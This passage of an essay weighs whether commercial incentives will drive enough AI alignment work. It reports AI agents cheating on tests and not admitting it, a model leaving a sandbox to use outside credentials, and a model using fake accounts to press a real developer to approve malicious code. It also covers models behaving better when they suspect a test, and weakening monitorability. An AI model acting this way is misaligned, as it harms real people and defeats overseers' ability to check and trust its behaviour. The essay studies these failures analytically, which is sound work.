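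That failure rate may be acceptable to customers but far too high for the world. Suppose people will repeat an operation a million times and a single failure would be a disaster. Critch calculated that to be even 55 percent sure of avoiding disaster, they need to be 99.99994 percent sure that each repetition is safe. No customer could tell from experience whether a product was that safe or only 99.9 percent safe, so customers are unlikely to pay for the difference.

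One alignment researcher who reviewed the essay disagreed with Critch about which risks were largest, but also had a lot of confidence in companies' incentives. The reviewer estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10 percent if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. Those odds would be excellent for most research problems, but they are intolerable when failure means an existential catastrophe.

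### Critch and Christiano

In 2021 Critch and Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings, discussed how an AI catastrophe might happen. Critch said he would want more new researchers to work on alignment if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted, but he didn't expect them to stop.

Christiano took him to mean that companies would try so hard that a few more researchers would make little difference. He gave four reasons to work on alignment anyway:

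1. Few people were working on it, so a few more would be a large proportional increase.
2. If companies were going to invest heavily later, early work would be especially valuable, because it is very difficult to expand a research field quickly.
3. AI might improve so fast that nobody could solve the problems just in time without having made a start.
4. For many purposes, people would be fairly happy with misaligned systems that seemed to do a good job, pleased the board and passed the best audits that people could understand.

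Critch replied that this wasn't his position. He didn't want alignment researchers to leave the field, because companies still needed them. But he thought a newcomer could do more good by studying how many AI systems and organisations would affect each other, since those effects would influence what companies wanted their AI to do. He was advising people on what to work on, not predicting that companies would succeed.

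Christiano's fourth reason is the most damaging to the argument from spending. The first three mean that companies may start too late, which more money could partly fix, but the fourth means that even rich companies may stop before they reach the threshold. How serious this is depends on which failures customers can detect.

### Which failures customers can detect

| Alignment problem | Can a customer detect a failure? | Who else might? |
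|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Usually, and quickly | Almost anyone |
| Honesty about finished work | Only by checking the work | Testers who know what the model actually did |
| Behaviour when nobody seems to be watching | Rarely | Developers and investigators with full records |
| Work too complex for people to check | No | Nobody reliably |

The market has done very well at getting models to follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained to follow instructions over answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Customers could see the improvement at once, and companies soon trained nearly all their chatbots in a similar way.

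Honesty about finished work is harder for customers to judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of models' hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models rarely admitted it afterwards or mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI used another model to search for cheating and checked this monitor against examples people had found. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

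In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. A customer who mistakenly gives an agent an impossible task would want it to say so, but may be pleased if it returns a convincing result instead.

If companies fix only what customers notice, visible failures can fall much faster than total failures. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 percent of its tasks, and customers can detect half of this cheating. If the company eliminates 90 percent of the detectable cheating and none of the rest, customers see cheating fall from 5 percent of tasks to 0.5 percent, but the true rate falls only from 10 percent to 5.5 percent. The company could also unintentionally make the problem worse if its training teaches the model to cheat less obviously.

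When nobody can check the work itself, researchers have to study substitutes. In 2023 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, with the weaker model standing in for a human supervisor. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor, and with an improved method it performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment requires. Research like this can make progress, but customers can't tell whether that progress is enough.

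### Can customers make agents trustworthy?

Perhaps the best reply to Christiano is that AI agents have to be trustworthy to sell. People can tolerate a chatbot that is occasionally dishonest, but a company that gives an agent access to its accounts will want good evidence that the agent won't misuse them. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that some tools, including monitoring, interpretability and automated attacks that look for weaknesses, can be profitable and also make very powerful AI safer. Customers who buy a monitor to stop agents leaking private data may help pay for one that can catch an agent plotting against its developer.

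The post says this depends on the assumption that methods that work on today's problems will also work on the ones that matter most. It also warns that customers may draw a safety company into other work. For example, an AI developer that buys safety tests may also ask for tests of capabilities or for training environments, which are more profitable. The post expects purely profit-driven companies to enter the market eventually, but possibly too late, since some of these risks need a solution before there are any accidents to learn from.

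Customers also press companies to relax safeguards. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions: Claude Fable, which is widely available, and Claude Mythos, which has looser restrictions on cybersecurity and biology and is mainly for vetted organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. The old safeguards blocked many harmless requests, and Anthropic says the new ones are as robust, so the change may be purely an improvement. But customers can tell when a request is blocked more easily than they can tell whether the safeguards have weakened.

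### Safety that comes with capability

Some safety problems may go away simply because models get more capable. To find out which ones, Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a capabilities score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning in *Safetywashing* (2024). They then calculated how closely these scores correlated with the models' scores on safety tests.

Many of the safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on a test of moral judgement each had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) didn't reliably improve with capability. Knowledge that could help someone make weapons increased with capability, which made more capable models more dangerous.

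Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing. When scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, the gains are still useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for everyone, but companies would have achieved most of them anyway. Tests on which scores don't improve with capability are a better guide to whether alignment needs separate work. A correlation across models also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher safety scores, because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

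In 2025 Ren and colleagues published a test called MASK that measures honesty separately from knowledge. They asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models often contradicted their earlier answers. Those models are now old, and some of their successors are probably more honest. The finding still matters because a test that scored only correct answers would have shown steady progress.

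### Claude Mythos 5

A clear recent example of an alignment failure came from a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was normal for its cyber tests at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on widely available models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

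AISI then tried to find out why by recreating the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. So the failures weren't only honest mistakes about what was real. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often.

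In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Later models did far better on a related test. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to see whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, as Pogorelec reports. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 3.3 percent.

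This more than twelvefold improvement within a few months counts in favour of the argument from spending. Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to stop its agents misusing other people's credentials, and it apparently knew how to make progress once it looked. But a government tester's published report did a lot to draw attention to this kind of behaviour, so market incentives weren't the only cause. The test was also meant to make breaking the rules easy, so the 3.1 percent isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

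### When a model suspects a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. If it behaves better under test than in use, good results can be misleading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of newer models' better behaviour is due to training and how much to evaluation awareness, according to XenoSpectrum.

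A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of scenarios, and breaks the rules at a rate a when it suspects one and b when it doesn't. Testers then observe a rate of

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test. Then a is zero, and b is the observed rate divided by (1 − q). If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96 percent of the sandbox scenarios, its observed rate of 3.1 percent would be consistent with breaking the rules 78 percent of the time when it suspected nothing. The true rate could also be far lower, so the test would rule out very little.

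The 96 percent figure is probably the wrong one to use, because it comes from a different test and because considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that fits the formula better. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its own behavioural tests, and another model judged whether awareness of being in a test had shaped a real choice. The model judged that it had in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. With 43 percent in the formula, the hidden rate could be at most 5.4 percent, which is much more reassuring.

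The comparison between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is also mildly encouraging. If good behaviour in the sandbox were mainly due to suspicion, the more suspicious model should have done noticeably better, but the two models' rates were almost the same. This is weak evidence, because the models differ in other ways and their suspicion in the sandbox may not match their suspicion in the other tests.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that its targets weren't real, so a test that looks artificial may exaggerate how badly a model would treat real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes the results look better or worse, or by how much.

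Researchers can partly measure this by changing a model's internal activity so that it is less inclined to think it is being tested, then checking whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) mentions that Anthropic did something like this with an earlier Mythos model, and argues that outside testers need enough access to do it too. Without that access, outside testers may soon find it hard to check companies' claims about loss of control.

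Outside checks on AI companies are still fairly weak. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of its models' risks, and METR reviewed the part about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the resulting paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. The reviewers expect better terms in future. Airline passengers can rely on a regulator that has much more power over aircraft makers than METR had over Anthropic.

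Testing before release is only part of what keeps agents safe. Companies also use one model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, so they can stop it before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. So even if models are behaving better, it may be getting harder to tell.

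### How much companies spend on alignment

Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on alignment, but it can be estimated roughly from the number of researchers. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice Aschenbrenner's estimate for early 2023. Even if each cost $1 million a year, the total would be $600 million. Anthropic alone has promised to pay $70 billion for computing in the next twelve months, more than 100 times as much.

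This comparison is unfair to the companies in some ways. Much of Anthropic's computing will serve customers, some will go to alignment research, and the number of researchers has probably grown since 2025. Alignment and capabilities are also hard to separate, since training a model to follow instructions improves both. But even if only a tenth of the $70 billion went to making models more capable, one company would be spending more than ten times as much on that as the whole field's researchers would cost.

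*The case for AGI safety products* suggests that AI safety could become a market like computer security, which it estimates at 5 to 10 percent of the IT market. The same share of Anthropic's $70 billion would be $3.5 billion to $7 billion. Companies could afford much more alignment research if they wanted it.

Alignment is a problem of unknown difficulty, and extra money does more for such problems when people have spent little on them so far. A few billion dollars might therefore help alignment a lot, provided that researchers have good enough ideas to spend it on. This is a reason to spend the money, but the argument from spending assumes that companies are already spending it.

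### Solving alignment in time

The deadline premise is hard to test in the case of alignment because nobody knows when the deadline is. The deadline is roughly when people can no longer correct a misaligned system after noticing the problem, and its timing depends on how fast AI improves and what companies let it do.

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power. On 2 December 2026, about seven months before the four-year deadline, AISI wrote that "alignment is not solved".

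OpenAI expected to make a great deal of money from AI and publicly promised resources for exactly this problem, but it then disbanded the team working on it. That is a good reason to discount announcements of future spending. But OpenAI has continued to do alignment research in other teams, so disbanding this one didn't mean that it had given up.

Companies can also move the deadline by holding models back. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

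An eleven-day pause is short, but it must have hurt a company in a race, and no customer had demanded it. It is good evidence that a company will stop for an incident it has detected, but weaker evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant losing a year to its rivals, or if the signs of danger were ambiguous.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold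 models back.

The report gives no number for "many" employees, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to journalists. But these employees have seen results that outsiders haven't, and many of them presumably own shares that would gain value from a successful release. Their doubts are therefore at least as informative as the confidence of investors who bought Anthropic's shares in the same month.

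Staff at the two companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers but remove whatever influence they have over how safe the models are. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment is more likely to come from its own use of its models than from customers' use. For those kinds of misalignment, the market may therefore have the least influence over the use that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

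### AI that does alignment research

The most hopeful argument about the deadline is that AI will speed up alignment research too. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that AI is making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times as fast. If alignment research speeds up by a similar amount, 600 researchers could accomplish far more than they could in 2023.

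If AI speeds up all research equally, it doesn't change which problem gets solved first. Suppose that without help from AI, dangerous capabilities would take another 10 years and alignment another 12. If AI makes both kinds of research 1.9 times as fast, dangerous capabilities arrive in 5.3 years and alignment in 6.3, which is a year too late. For alignment to arrive in time, AI would have to speed it up at least 1.2 times as much as it speeds up capabilities.

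Companies could give alignment a larger share of their AI researchers much faster than they could hire and train new people, which partly answers Christiano's point about how difficult it is to expand a field. *The case for AGI safety products* estimated that someone could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, mostly on building tests, monitoring agents and attacking models to find their weaknesses. It also said that this work still needed too much human intervention to make good use of much more computing.

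AI probably helps most with work that people can check automatically, as it did in mathematics. Some alignment research is like that, such as finding prompts that make a model break its rules. Other parts are more like drug discovery, where a good score on a poor test can mislead everyone. It is much harder, for example, to check whether a new training method has made a model honest or only better at seeming honest. If an AI doing this research reports that the method worked, its developers have to know whether to believe it, so they already need the AI to have some of the honesty that the research is supposed to produce.
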